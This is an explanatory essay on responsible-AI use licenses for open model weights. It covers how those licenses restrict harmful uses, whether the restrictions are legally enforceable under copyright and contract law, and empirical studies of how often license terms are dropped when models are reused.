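Companies list different restrictions in their licenses but largely share the same concerns. For the 2024 study, McDuff and colleagues compared 77 clauses from seven licenses and sorted them into 22 types of restriction. Almost all the licenses addressed discrimination, disinformation and lawbreaking, but only some covered medical or military uses. A developer of robotics software said in an interview that a license for robots needed to ban destroying people's property, which licenses written for text and images had not needed to do.

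One response to the growing number of licenses was a website that assembles a license from standard parts. The user chooses what to license (a model, source code or an application) and whether to allow open use, proprietary use or research only. The site then includes ten compulsory clauses and offers fifteen optional ones. Between March 13, 2024 and May 16, 2025, people used it to make 308 licenses, not counting obvious tests.

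More than half of these licenses covered models, nearly half covered source code, and some covered both. About half of the users customized the clauses. They tended to choose more restrictions for models than for source code. Clauses on deliberate deception, lawbreaking and malware appeared most often, and clauses on activities that risk death or injury appeared least often. McDuff and colleagues suggest that this is because people find it hard to imagine how a text generator could cause a death. The ranking partly reflects the tool's design, though, since its ten compulsory clauses appear in every license.

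Research-only licenses were the most popular type. Many of these users evidently wanted to prohibit commercial use as well as the listed harms, and OpenRAIL would not have let them. The generated licenses were applied to projects in marine monitoring, autonomous driving and medical analysis, among others, but the study counts licenses created, not licenses in use.

### Vague clauses and the open-source objection

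The lawyer Kate Downing has criticized behavioral-use clauses as vague, and the Stable Diffusion license contains examples. It forbids using the model to "disparage" others, which seems to cover an unflattering cartoon of a politician. Its ban on interpreting medical results makes no exception for doctors. Another clause prohibits uses that have "the effect of" harming people on the basis of their social behavior, whatever the user intended.

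BigCode's revisions address some of this. Its medical clause covers only advice intended to replace a professional's, and its discrimination clauses require intent. It also added "intentionally" to the ban on disparagement, but a cartoonist who disparages someone on purpose would still violate it. The revised license defines harm to include financial and reputational damage, but the definition is not exhaustive. Requiring intent makes the rules fairer to users but makes violations harder to prove, because a fake document or a biased decision does not by itself show what its maker intended.

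BigCode concedes that the list does not cover every harmful use and describes the drafting as a balance between clauses that are too general and clauses that miss dangerous cases. The RAIL Initiative says a user whose purpose is forbidden but harmless can ask the licensor for an exception. This works best when the licensor is easy to contact, as a company usually is. BLOOM's license names "the participants of BigScience" as licensor, so a hospital seeking an exception might not know whom to ask.

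The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objects to use restrictions even when they are precise. Chae and colleagues point out that the definition forbids discrimination against fields of endeavor, so a license that excludes military work, for example, does not qualify. This principle comes from the free-software movement, whose first freedom is to run a program for any purpose. Use restrictions also make it harder to combine components, because a developer has to satisfy every license at once. McDuff and colleagues note that the GPL, a common copyleft license, may prevent the developer from licensing the result under OpenRAIL. Someone who combines models under different RAIL licenses will most likely have to follow the stricter restrictions.

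BigCode accepts that its license is not open source by this definition, but says that a model's creators should do what they can to prevent harm while still releasing it openly. McDuff and colleagues say in the 2025 study that they want the clauses to be optional. They acknowledge that restrictive licenses could slow research or leave people unsure what they may do.

BigCode's concession largely settles the argument over the name, but whether restrictions do more good than harm is harder to settle. They somewhat burden careful users as soon as those users read the license, but help only if they change the behavior of careless or malicious ones. Mitchell thinks a credible legal threat can change behavior surprisingly well among people who read the terms and could be found. It has less effect on people who are anonymous or have no money to lose.

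### Changes of mind

Some developers have switched between licenses with and without use restrictions. Stable Diffusion started under a behavioral-use license, moved to an open-source one and then returned to a RAIL license, according to the 2025 study by McDuff and colleagues. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put use restrictions on its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT license. McDuff and colleagues think developers are unsure about clauses that no court has tested and nobody has standardized.

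A model's license can also depend on the license of its training data. The Allen Institute for AI first released Dolma, a training dataset, under a license with use restrictions. It later switched Dolma to a license without them, which allowed it to release OLMo, a family of models trained on the data, under Apache 2.0.

Google made the clearest break from use conditions on April 2, 2026, when it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. Google says in *Gemma 4* (2026) that developers can now build without having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service." By then, people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants. The old terms still apply to the older models, so anyone who fine-tunes Gemma 3 has to pass on prohibitions that Gemma 4's license doesn't contain.

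Alibaba has moved toward permissive licenses for its smaller models and kept more control over its largest. The programmer Simon Willison noted that with Qwen2, in June 2024, the company switched most models from its own license to Apache 2.0 but kept the 72-billion-parameter version under the old license. In August 2026, it again licensed a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, more permissively than its largest. According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026), the 2.4-trillion-parameter version came with a custom license that reportedly requires some high-revenue businesses to negotiate separately.

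TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released its flagship in November. On Hugging Face, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page labels the license "kimi-k3.1-pro." Users can infer from a custom label like this that the license has special terms, but not whether those terms concern harm, revenue or both.

The DeepSeek and Gemma releases removed prohibitions on harmful uses, while the best-documented new condition of 2026, on Alibaba's largest model, is commercial. This fits developers' incentives, because a commercial term can bring them money, whereas a harm clause mostly protects strangers and makes the model less attractive to cautious companies. However, a handful of releases cannot establish a trend, and Stable Diffusion returned to a RAIL license, which restricts harmful uses.

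### Who writes the rules

Under Ostrom's third principle, users have a say in the rules, and BigScience came closest to that when drafting its license. Its list of restricted uses reflects what its members considered harmful in light of a shared ethical charter, and the RAIL Initiative calls the result a community effort. BigCode credits thirteen co-authors. But both groups consisted of people who make and license models, and someone who downloads BLOOM can send comments but has no vote.

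BigCode lets downstream companies replace its restrictions with similar ones that serve the same purpose, for example when their customer contracts already contain equivalent clauses. This is closer to Ostrom's second principle, that rules should fit local conditions, since the companies can adapt the wording but not change its purpose.

IEEE, an engineering association, has published a standard for responsible AI licensing, IEEE 2840. McDuff and colleagues expect it could make licenses more consistent and their adoption easier to track. Drafting a standard can involve more organizations than a single developer would include, but each developer still decides whether to use the standard.

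Meta and Google set their terms alone, and because the forbidden uses are listed in separate policies, they can revise them without rewriting the license. The Llama 4 policy directs readers to Meta's website for the "most recent copy," and Google's *Terms of Use archive* links to earlier versions of the Gemma terms. A person who downloaded a model last year may find a different list at the same address today. The Stable Diffusion list is part of the license and has no amendment procedure. This protects users from a licensor who changes the rules, but a badly drafted clause stays in force for that release.

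The Freedom of Development Project may publish new versions of its *Fair AI Public License*, and users may choose to follow a later one unless a contributor has specified otherwise. The prohibited uses continue to apply whichever version they choose. Because users can choose between versions but don't write them, they have less say over the terms than the farmers in a *zanjera* had over their rules.

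Mitchell's proposals would give power to the people harmed rather than to downloaders. According to Mitchell, a stronger license could require downstream developers to enforce the terms and report suspected violations to the original developer, and could state explicitly that victims can enforce the restrictions themselves. Victims would then not have to rely on a licensor that had lost nothing, but they would still need to find out who harmed them and which model that person used.

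## Whether the conditions bind in law

Mitchell's proposals depend on someone being able to take violators to court. A licensor's two main grounds for suing are copyright and contract, and model licenses usually rely on both. Copyright binds everyone, so a person who copies a protected work needs the owner's permission even if they have never seen the license, whereas a contract binds only the people who agreed to it.

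Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, examine these grounds under US law and doubt that either will help a licensor much. Peter Henderson is a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley is a law professor at Stanford. They would welcome it if developers could not enforce terms that block competitors. They see a real drawback in losing the terms against harmful uses, but would prefer that legislatures prohibit those uses directly.

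### Whether anyone owns the weights

The US Copyright Office registers only works over which a person exercised "creative control." In 2023 it compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, because the user describes a picture and the machine determines how to make it. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning probably rules out copyright in weights. Developers choose the training data and method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

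One objection to denying copyright in weights is that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though programmers do not write it by hand. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of a program that a person wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original. This is persuasive for a model trained on a large scrape of the web. It seems less so for a small model whose developer wrote or selected every training example. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that researchers can train a model toward a political viewpoint and can edit some specific behaviors. Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, in *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024), consider it an open question whether trainers gain authorship of the weights by choosing the data, algorithms and parameters.

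A developer could also claim copyright in something connected to the weights. The software that runs a model is probably protected, but users can run most published weights with other software. A creative selection of training data can also be protected, but taking whatever is available on the web is not creative. Even when the selection is protected, a model rarely resembles its training set closely enough to count as a derivative of it. Henderson and Lemley consider whether a developer could make a model memorize a text the developer owns, so that anyone who copies the weights also copies the text. They doubt that a company would argue this in court, because AI companies facing copyright suits have maintained that their models do not normally store the works they trained on.

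Those suits raise the separate question of whether weights are a copy of the training works. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that the US statute does not settle this question, and that a work counts as "fixed" in weights if people can reliably reproduce it from them. Even then, the copyright in that work belongs to whoever wrote it, which usually isn't the developer.

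Meta has claimed copyright in Llama's weights in takedown notices, but these notices don't establish that the copyright exists. Chae and colleagues wrote in 2026 that there was still no settled precedent, and they too thought protection unlikely. A licensor who sues for infringement would therefore have to show that copyright protects the weights before the court considered what the license forbids.

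### Clicks, links and copies from strangers

A contract claim avoids the question of authorship, at least at first, but the licensor must show that the user agreed to the terms. Whether the licensor can do so depends heavily on how the user obtained the model.

Licensors are in the strongest position when users must click to accept the terms. US courts generally enforce such agreements, and by late 2024 Meta and Stability AI both required this for downloads from their official repositories. If the terms are only behind a link, enforceability depends on how visible the link was. Henderson and Lemley report that most courts want reasonable notice and a conspicuous link on the front page, which they regard as a low bar. Chae and colleagues emphasize that courts have been skeptical of linked terms that users had no reason to notice. A policy that the model's own page never mentions, like Alibaba's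 for Qwen, would presumably not bind users under either account.

The licensor's position is weakest when someone gets the model from a third party. Henderson and Lemley found a website where people could use Stable Diffusion without seeing any terms, and they note that users regularly re-upload models with the license changed or missing. A person who downloads one of these copies has not agreed to the original terms. In a similar dispute in January 2024, a federal court in California rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, which had scraped Facebook and Instagram, because Bright Data could reach the public pages without logging in.

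A flow-down clause is meant to solve this, but the chain of contracts ends with the first person who passes on the weights without the terms. The licensor may have a claim against that person for breaking the clause, but not against the people who downloaded from them. Courts have sometimes enforced terms attached to software against its later holders, though Henderson and Lemley say that judges disfavor such restrictions on things the licensor does not own.

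Contracts are much more likely to bind a company that downloads the weights from the official page than someone who takes the first copy they find in a search.

### Conditions and promises

Even if copyright protects the weights, the owner's remedy depends on whether the user broke a condition or a covenant. A license might permit copying only if the user keeps a notice attached, which is a condition, or it might permit copying and have the user promise to keep the notice, which is a covenant. A user who breaks a condition is copying without permission, so the owner can sue for infringement. If the term is a covenant, the user still has permission to copy, and the owner can sue only for breach of contract.

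A licensor is much better off with a claim for copyright infringement than one for breach of contract. A court can order an infringer to stop and, if the work was registered in time, can award statutory damages without proof of loss. For breach of contract, US courts usually award only the money the licensor lost, which may be nothing if the licensor gave the model away.

In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that terms in an open-source software license were enforceable copyright conditions. This matters because free software developers have no price they can use to show a court what they lost. Two years later, in *MDY v. Blizzard*, another appeals court limited this approach, holding that breaking a term can be infringement only if the term is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution.

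By that test, a flow-down clause should do fairly well because it regulates distribution. A ban on harassment is harder to connect to copying, since the harm would be the same if the harasser had written the messages by hand. BigCode's license states that compliance is a condition of the grant, which helps with the first distinction but may not satisfy the test in *MDY*. If there is no copyright in the weights, the wording makes no difference because nobody needs permission to copy them.

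### When copyright law overrides a contract

In the United States, a licensor who falls back on contract law may find the claim blocked. Contract is state law, and federal copyright law displaces ("preempts") state claims that amount to copyright under another name. This can happen even if the material has no copyright, because Congress left facts and methods free for everyone to use, and a website could otherwise restrict them through its terms.

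Courts disagree about when federal copyright law preempts contract terms. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one appeals court held that a simple contract is not equivalent to copyright because it requires an agreement, and many courts have followed it. In 2022, another appeals court held that federal law preempted a claim by Genius, a site where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius, which did not own the lyrics, had accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a trial judge went further, objecting that terms imposed on hundreds of millions of users would amount to a private copyright system, although he thought state privacy laws could survive preemption.

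Henderson and Lemley apply these cases to three kinds of model terms:

| Term | Prospects against preemption | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| No training of competing models | Worst | It controls copying and derivatives, as in the Genius case |
| No commercial use | Mixed | Some courts may treat it like a promise to pay, which often survives |
| No harmful use | Best, though uncertain | Impersonation or malware raises concerns other than copying |

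So the terms that protect strangers are more likely to survive this objection than the terms that protect revenue. The judge in *X Corp.* might have rejected both kinds, since a ban on harmful uses also imposes terms on the public at large. Henderson and Lemley expect policy to influence judges on this question, and think it should.

### Anti-hacking laws

Some model terms forbid removing safety training, and a developer might try to enforce those terms under anti-hacking laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorized access to computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person with lawful access does not violate the Act merely by using that access in a forbidden way. A user who removes a filter from downloaded weights already has access to the whole model, so Henderson and Lemley think calling this hacking is a stretch.

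The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, probably does not help either. In 2024 the Copyright Office took the position that bypassing a model's guardrails, including by fine-tuning, is not circumvention under that law.

### A use policy beside a permissive license

Developers who choose Apache 2.0 give up most of these arguments. Chae and colleagues explain why by citing the license's provisions. Section 2 grants broad rights to use, modify and redistribute the work, with no limit on purpose. Section 4 lists the conditions for redistribution, which do not include obeying a separate use policy. Users also don't have to accept further terms before using the work. The license does not explicitly ban use restrictions, but a user accused of breaking one could answer that the license already permitted the use.

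A developer could try to impose use conditions on an Apache-licensed file by making people accept a use policy before they download it. That might create a contract with the first downloader. But unless the policy also restricted sharing, which would contradict the license, the downloader could give the file to anyone under Apache alone, and the policy would not bind those recipients.

Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache license that includes the use policy as an exhibit, covers rights other than copyright, and states whether people may train other models on the output. This would remove the contradiction between the documents, but it could not give the developer ownership of the weights if the law does not.

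Combining models creates further contradictions. Duan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Current Model Licensing Practices Are Dragging Us into a Quagmire*, reviewed the most widely adopted licenses and used Hugging Face repositories to illustrate the legal risks. Chae and colleagues sort the problems into licenses that do not suit models, too many different licenses, and licenses that conflict. For example, DeepSeek's distilled models are other developers' models trained further on DeepSeek's output. They carry the MIT license but also remain subject to the licenses of the models they started from, so a user who reads only "MIT" could break the original models' terms without knowing it.

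Software licenses also leave some basic questions open when applied to models. Programmers mostly agree on what it means to modify a program or link two programs. It is less clear whether a model's answers, or another model trained on them, are derivatives of the original model. Duan and colleagues have drafted a new set of licenses, ModelGo, to deal with such problems. The new licenses can reduce the confusion only if developers stop using some of the old ones.

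### Who can sue, and for what loss

Normally the licensor sues. Its loss from a commercial breach is the unpaid fee, but a harmful use may cost it nothing. Henderson and Lemley imagine OpenAI suing the people behind a disinformation campaign on the theory that the publicity had damaged the company. A company might persuade a court of that, but it would have trouble quantifying the damage, and a loose group of volunteers such as BigScience would have even more trouble.

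The person harmed is not a party to the license. California law sometimes allows an outsider to enforce a contract made for their benefit, and a lawsuit against the television maker Vizio may show how far this extends to public licenses. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that defends free software, bought a Vizio television that ran Linux. Linux's copyleft license, the GPL, requires companies that distribute the software to provide its source code. According to the Conservancy, Vizio refused to provide the complete code. In October 2021 the Conservancy sued as a purchaser, claiming rights under the license between Vizio and the programmers.

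Earlier US suits over the GPL had all come from copyright holders, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). Vizio first moved the case to a federal court, which sent it back after holding that copyright law did not preempt the contract claim. Mitchell's *Wrong About GPLs* (2023) identifies the two legal points in dispute as preemption and whether the Conservancy is an intended beneficiary of the contract. The state court later refused to decide the beneficiary question without a trial. Under the test it applied, outsiders must show that they would benefit from the contract, that benefiting them was a motivating purpose of the parties, and that letting them sue fits the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations.

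FOSS Force's *Docket Traffic Jam Delays Software Freedom Conservancy vs Vizio Trial* (2026) reports that on December 4, 2025 the judge tentatively agreed that Vizio owed the Conservancy the code. On December 23 she ruled that the license did not require Vizio to supply code that would still work when reinstalled on the television, a claim FOSS Force says the Conservancy had never made. Today's General Counsel's *What the Vizio Ruling Means for Open Source* (2026) noted that it was still unresolved whether end users can enforce the license.

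The court then canceled the January trial. PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial* gave August 10, 2026 as the new date. Slashdot's *Yearslong Fight Over Users' Right To Tweak Smart TV Software*, which quotes a report from that May, says the Conservancy expected a ruling three to six months after the trial. That would put the ruling in November 2026 at the earliest. Ostrom's sixth principle calls for quick and cheap ways to settle disputes, and this dispute had lasted almost five years by the date set for trial.

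A win for the Conservancy would only partly help victims of misuse. The GPL lets recipients of software ask for the code. A victim of harassment usually receives no software and appears in a model license only as one of the unnamed "others" whom users may not harass. Protecting such people could well count as a motivating purpose of the clause. It is harder to say that a developer and millions of downloaders expected any of those people to be able to sue, so Mitchell would have the license explicitly state that they can.

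### A harasser with a re-uploaded model

Suppose a company publishes an image generator under a license that forbids harassment and requires anyone who shares the model to pass the ban on. A hobbyist clicks to accept the license, fine-tunes the model to make realistic nudes, and uploads the result without the license. A man downloads the hobbyist's version without clicking to accept any terms, makes fake nude images of a colleague, and posts them.

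| Who sues whom | Ground | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Company sues the man | Copyright | The weights may have no copyright, and the ban may not be a condition |
| Company sues the man | Contract | He agreed to nothing |
| Company sues the hobbyist | Contract | The company has little loss to prove |
| Colleague sues the man | The license | He made no contract that she could enforce |
| Colleague sues the hobbyist | The company's contract, as a beneficiary | She must show that it was meant to benefit her and that the missing license caused her harm |
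| Colleague sues the man | Privacy or harassment law | She must find out who he is |

The company's contract claim against the hobbyist is the simplest of the claims based on the license. The hobbyist accepted the terms and broke the flow-down clause, regardless of what the man did later. But winning would bring the company little money, and the images would still be online. The colleague's claim against the hobbyist is more interesting because she did suffer a loss. The hobbyist would reply that a man willing to do this would have ignored the license anyway.

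If the hobbyist had kept the license and required users to click to accept it, the man would have been bound by a contract, probably with the hobbyist. The hobbyist would have no obvious reason to enforce it, and to enforce it herself, the colleague would have to show that it was made for her benefit. The contract might give her an extra claim, but she would first have to identify the man, and she could then use ordinary privacy or harassment law against him without knowing which model he used.

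The outcome might be different for a company that took the hobbyist's version and sold access to it in breach of a commercial term. The licensor's legal case would be no stronger, because the company also agreed to nothing when it downloaded the file. But the company has an address and customers, and it may prefer buying a license to paying for a test case.

### What courts have decided

As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce a responsible-use term on a model. They thought there were "perfect test cases," since Stable Diffusion's license forbids much of what people do when they make intimate images without consent. In 2025, McDuff and colleagues still described use clauses as untested in court. These statements concern developers enforcing their own terms, not how often governments prosecute the same conduct under other laws.

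Cost can't be the whole explanation, because some licensors are among the largest companies in the world. Henderson and Lemley suggest that developers also fear the precedents they might set. Many of them train on material scraped from websites whose terms forbid scraping. A developer that persuaded a court to enforce online terms strictly would strengthen the case of website owners suing AI companies. If it lost, the ruling could establish a broader rule of preemption that would affect other developers too.

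McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) argue in *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary*, the conference version of their study of license adoption, that license terms deter misuse even without aggressive enforcement, because corporations have legal teams to make sure they comply. An untested clause can still worry a careful lawyer, perhaps more than a clause whose limits are known. But legal threats in general do little to deter anonymous users, as Mitchell noted, and McDuff and colleagues don't measure how much misuse the terms deter.

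Public authorities have sued over misuse of open models without waiting for licensors to act. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that used modified open models to make intimate images of people without their consent. The city seeks an injunction and civil penalties under California's unfair competition law, so it does not have to show that anyone accepted a model license.

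### How public law treats the licenses

Some lawmakers have tried to make license terms part of regulation. California's AI Transparency Act requires covered developers to put hidden markers in generated content so that people can trace it. A developer that licenses its system to others must require them, by contract, to keep the marking feature. If the developer learns that a licensee has disabled the feature, it must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system.

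The duty to stop is in the statute, so it does not depend on whether copyright protects the weights. It may still depend on who counts as a licensee, which again raises the problem of re-uploaded copies. The 96 hours also do not begin until the developer learns of the change.

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises the president, mentioned a more direct option: a government agency could review and approve model licenses before developers release the weights. Meta had told the NTIA that Llama 2's acceptable use policy prohibits specific high-risk uses. Henderson and Lemley advise policymakers not to take such assurances at face value until a court has tested the terms.

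A developer that imposes use conditions could lose an exemption under the European Union's AI Act. Chae and colleagues explain that the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build on them. Models under a "free and open-source license" are generally exempt. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, so the choice of license doesn't affect this duty for the largest models.

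For smaller models, the exemption from documentation depends largely on what "free and open-source" means. If regulators applied the Open Source Initiative's definition, a developer that banned harassment would have to produce documentation that a developer with no bans could skip. But the Act does not adopt that definition, and regulators could accept a ban aimed at safety while rejecting a limit on commercial use. Losing the exemption would also have some benefit, because the documentation covers useful information such as training data and a model's limitations.

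Another approach is to stop relying on the license to prevent harm. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), which assesses how AI fits the standard for openly shared technology that serves the public, says the core limitation of responsible-AI licenses is that they can't be enforced downstream. It gives this as part of the reason for putting the "do no harm" requirement in separate indicators of the standard.

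## How often license terms survive when models are reused

If someone passes a model on without its license terms, the licensor usually has no contract claim against later recipients. To find out how often this happens, researchers have compared the licenses of models with the licenses of what people built from them. They call the loss or replacement of terms license drift. Four of the studies below share authors at Queen's University in Canada and much of their method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

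Most of these studies compare labels, meaning the license names that appear in a model's metadata or that a program can recognize in a project's files. A use-restricted license generally requires that the next recipient get a copy of the terms. Labels don't show whether anyone then uses the model in a forbidden way.

### From models to applications

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected metadata on 1.6 million models up to April 2025. They searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, for Python files that named any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes. They then checked that the code loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. This left 136,375 repositories, or project folders, which used 6,999 models in total. They identified the licenses in each repository with a scanner called ScanCode.

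They sorted the licenses into categories. One category, "ML licenses," includes the RAIL family and the Llama licenses. Of 362,424 links between a model and a repository, they counted 128,568 (35.5 percent) as violations of the model's license. In 84.9 percent of these violations, the model had an ML license and the repository had a permissive one. Only 0.4 percent of the repositories using a model with an ML license had an ML license themselves.

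The 35.5 percent depends heavily on how they scored that one kind of change. The rate was 3.2 percent when they applied the rules behind a European Commission licensing tool, which cover conventional licenses but miss restrictions on use. Even under their own rules, excluding the three most common changes from an ML license leaves about 18,000 violations, or 5 percent of the links.

The baseline is how common each license category is on GitHub overall. If developers ignored model licenses when choosing their own, the two columns below would match.

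| License category | Share of all licenses found in repositories | Share of repositories with it when their model had it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Copyleft | 6.3% | 25.3% |
| Noncommercial | 0.9% | 6.7% |
| Share-alike | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| ML licenses | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Permissive licenses seem to survive mainly because nearly everyone on GitHub uses one. The other categories appear more often than expected from the first column, so some developers may be taking the model's license into account. Of these categories, though, only copyleft survives at least a quarter of the time. Hardly anyone puts an ML license on application code, whatever model the application uses.

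*Don't Trust the Label*, a July follow-up by Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), traced 232,270 chains, each running from a training dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3 percent of them, at least one of the three had no recognizable license. In the other 87,639 chains, ML licenses survived the step from model to application 4.2 percent of the time, and copyleft licenses survived it 39.0 percent of the time.

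At the earlier step, from dataset to model, a much larger share of ML licenses survived, 55.8 percent. Datasets and models are both hosted on Hugging Face, so the steepest loss comes when a model moves to GitHub. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026), a separate study, found that licensing practices on the two sites differ significantly.

The follow-up also found that 314 of the 321 applications that used BigCode's StarCoder and had a recognizable license had dropped the ML category. Jewitt and colleagues conclude that no record of the model's prohibitions survives in those 314, but their method can't establish this because they compared only the labels that ScanCode recognized. An application could still describe the restrictions in its README or link to StarCoder's page.

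### Why one study found 0.4 percent and the other 4.2

The two studies looked at different applications and counted them differently, so the higher figure does not mean that developers became ten times more careful within a year.

The follow-up includes only models that declare their training data, which 7.1 percent of models on Hugging Face do. Its method resembles that of a February audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), which excluded applications with no GitHub stars. That filter alone cut the February sample from 167,959 applications to 66,819. The 2025 audit filtered models by popularity but did not filter applications that way, so it probably included many class exercises and abandoned experiments.

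The survival rate also depends on the unit counted. The 2025 audit counted links between models and repositories. The follow-up counted chains, so an application appears once for every dataset behind its model. Suppose 100 applications use models under ML licenses and one of them keeps the license. Counted as links, the survival rate is 1 percent. If that application's model lists five datasets and every other model lists one, there are 104 chains, five of which keep the license, and the rate is 4.8 percent. Counting chains could also lower the rate, if the models whose licenses are dropped list more datasets.

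The follow-up's survival rates also exclude applications with no license. Of all its chains in which the model had a known license, 24.9 percent ended at such an application, and counting those as losses would lower the rates.

Both studies still find that the license label rarely reaches the application. They cover only public Python code that names fairly popular models, which is a limited part of open-weight use. Neither would include a company's private product, where a lawyer may have checked the licenses.

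### From one model to the next

Someone who fine-tunes a model and posts the result is passing on a version of the original weights, so a flow-down clause plainly applies. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg compared licenses across 320,065 pairs of a parent model and a fine-tuned version, and found that the license changed in 14.98 percent of them. Licenses change far more often between models and applications, but over 60 percent of the licenses on Hugging Face are Apache 2.0 or MIT, which fine-tuners have little reason to replace.

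When licenses changed, they mostly moved in one direction. The three researchers ranked the 20 most common licenses so that as many changes as possible went from a higher-ranked license to a lower-ranked one, and in the best ranking 84 percent did. Gemma, Llama and OpenRAIL licenses were mostly near the top, and the bottom eight were mainly permissive and copyleft licenses.

Google's terms for Gemma prohibited certain uses, including sexual chatbots, and had a flow-down clause requiring derivatives to carry the same restrictions. Yet when a derivative's license differed from Gemma's, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such limits. Google's own move to Apache 2.0 cannot explain this, because it came with Gemma 4 in 2026, after the August 2025 study. The example shows that the changes were mostly toward permissive licenses, but not how many Gemma derivatives changed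 license.

The study could trace a model to its parent only if the uploader had recorded the link on Hugging Face. Someone who deliberately removes a license also has reason to omit the parent's name, so licenses may change more often than the study found.

### Filling in the missing labels

Many models have no license label to compare. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) found no license label on 188,976 of 317,133 language models, or about 60 percent, in a snapshot from January 2025. Popular models are more likely to have a license. Chae and colleagues found an explicit one on 85 percent of the 500 most downloaded models.

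Ajibode and colleagues trained a classifier to predict missing license labels from each model's tags and its configuration file, which holds the technical settings needed to load the model. The classifier predicted the declared license correctly for 74.2 percent of the models left out of its training. Adding the predicted labels raised the number of license chains they could trace from 60,965 to 131,356.

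With the predictions included, the share of license sequences containing an incompatible step rose slightly, from 34.8 percent (87 of 250) to 36.8 percent (154 of 419). Each distinct sequence, such as Llama 3 followed by Apache 2.0, counts once, whether it occurs in one chain or thousands. The share of chains affected was much lower. Before any prediction, about 92 percent of chains kept the same label from beginning to end, if the catch-all label "other" counts as one license, so incompatible changes of label can have affected at most about 8 percent.

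If both labels in a pair are predictions and their errors are independent, both will be right only about 55 percent of the time (0.742 × 0.742). A wrong prediction can make a license appear to change when it did not, or hide a real change. Even a correct prediction of what an uploader would have chosen does not give anyone permission to use the model.

Commercial terms also change when models are reused. In the declared data, the most common incompatibility was a noncommercial license followed by one that allows commercial use, which made up 44.7 percent of recorded conflicts. Changes from Llama or Gemma licenses to ordinary ones made up 19.3 percent, and changes from RAIL licenses to others made up 5.3 percent.

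### Missing license texts

Permissive licenses require very little, mainly that anyone redistributing the work keep the license text and copyright notice. They are a useful comparison with licenses that restrict use, because a developer who fails to keep even the text and notice probably isn't objecting to use restrictions.

The February audit found that 95.8 percent of 4,077 models labeled with a permissive license (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD) lacked the full license text, as did 96.5 percent of 1,015 datasets. Well-known organizations did no better. Of 462 models and datasets from fifteen of the most followed organizations on Hugging Face, seven had both the license text and a copyright notice. Applications on GitHub were much more thorough about their own licenses, with 91.9 percent including the text and 74.2 percent including both the text and a copyright notice.

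Jewitt and colleagues warn that labeling a model with a permissive license without including the license text leaves the grant legally uncertain. They may be right, though owners who omit the text from their own models have not broken their own license. In practice, the omission is a problem because later users cannot pass on a text they never received.

To get around this, the audit also checked whether applications that used the few models with both elements included those models' copyright notices. The notice appeared in 121 of 2,104 cases, or 5.75 percent. The search looked for the original wording, ignoring punctuation and capitals, so a reworded notice would count as missing.

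The audit left out RAIL and Llama licenses, so these figures don't measure how often use restrictions survive. But they make it harder to argue that developers drop those licenses mainly to escape the restrictions, because most developers also drop notices that would take almost no effort to keep.

### When a changed label is a breach

An MIT license on an application covers its developers' code but does not change the license of the model it uses, and the two licenses can lawfully differ. Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2025 audit. They read ML licenses as requiring an application to include the model's original terms even if its own code is under another license. The right test is therefore whether the application includes those terms, and comparing license categories only approximates it.

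The approximation is somewhat useful because ScanCode can find several licenses in one repository, so it might have found a copy of StarCoder's license in the usual place. But it would miss terms kept elsewhere. When the February auditors checked a similar search against full scans of 380 applications, they found that the search had missed every license in 57 of them.

It is also unclear how many of these applications distribute a model. The audits search for code that loads a model by name. Such code typically downloads the weights from Hugging Face when somebody runs it, so the repository contains no copy. Its developer could argue that users get the model and its terms from the model's own page. This argument is weaker for an application that runs as an online service, because CreativeML OpenRAIL-M counts that as distribution.

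The relabeled Gemma models are better evidence of breach than the StarCoder applications, because anyone who uploads fine-tuned weights is clearly distributing them. Even so, an uploader could choose the Apache label for their changes and include Google's agreement in the same folder, so confirming a breach would require checking the folder.

Four imaginary cases illustrate how label, notice and conduct can come apart:

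| Case | Label | Were the model's terms passed on? | Is the use harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programming tool with MIT code includes StarCoder's license in its files | Changed | Yes | No |
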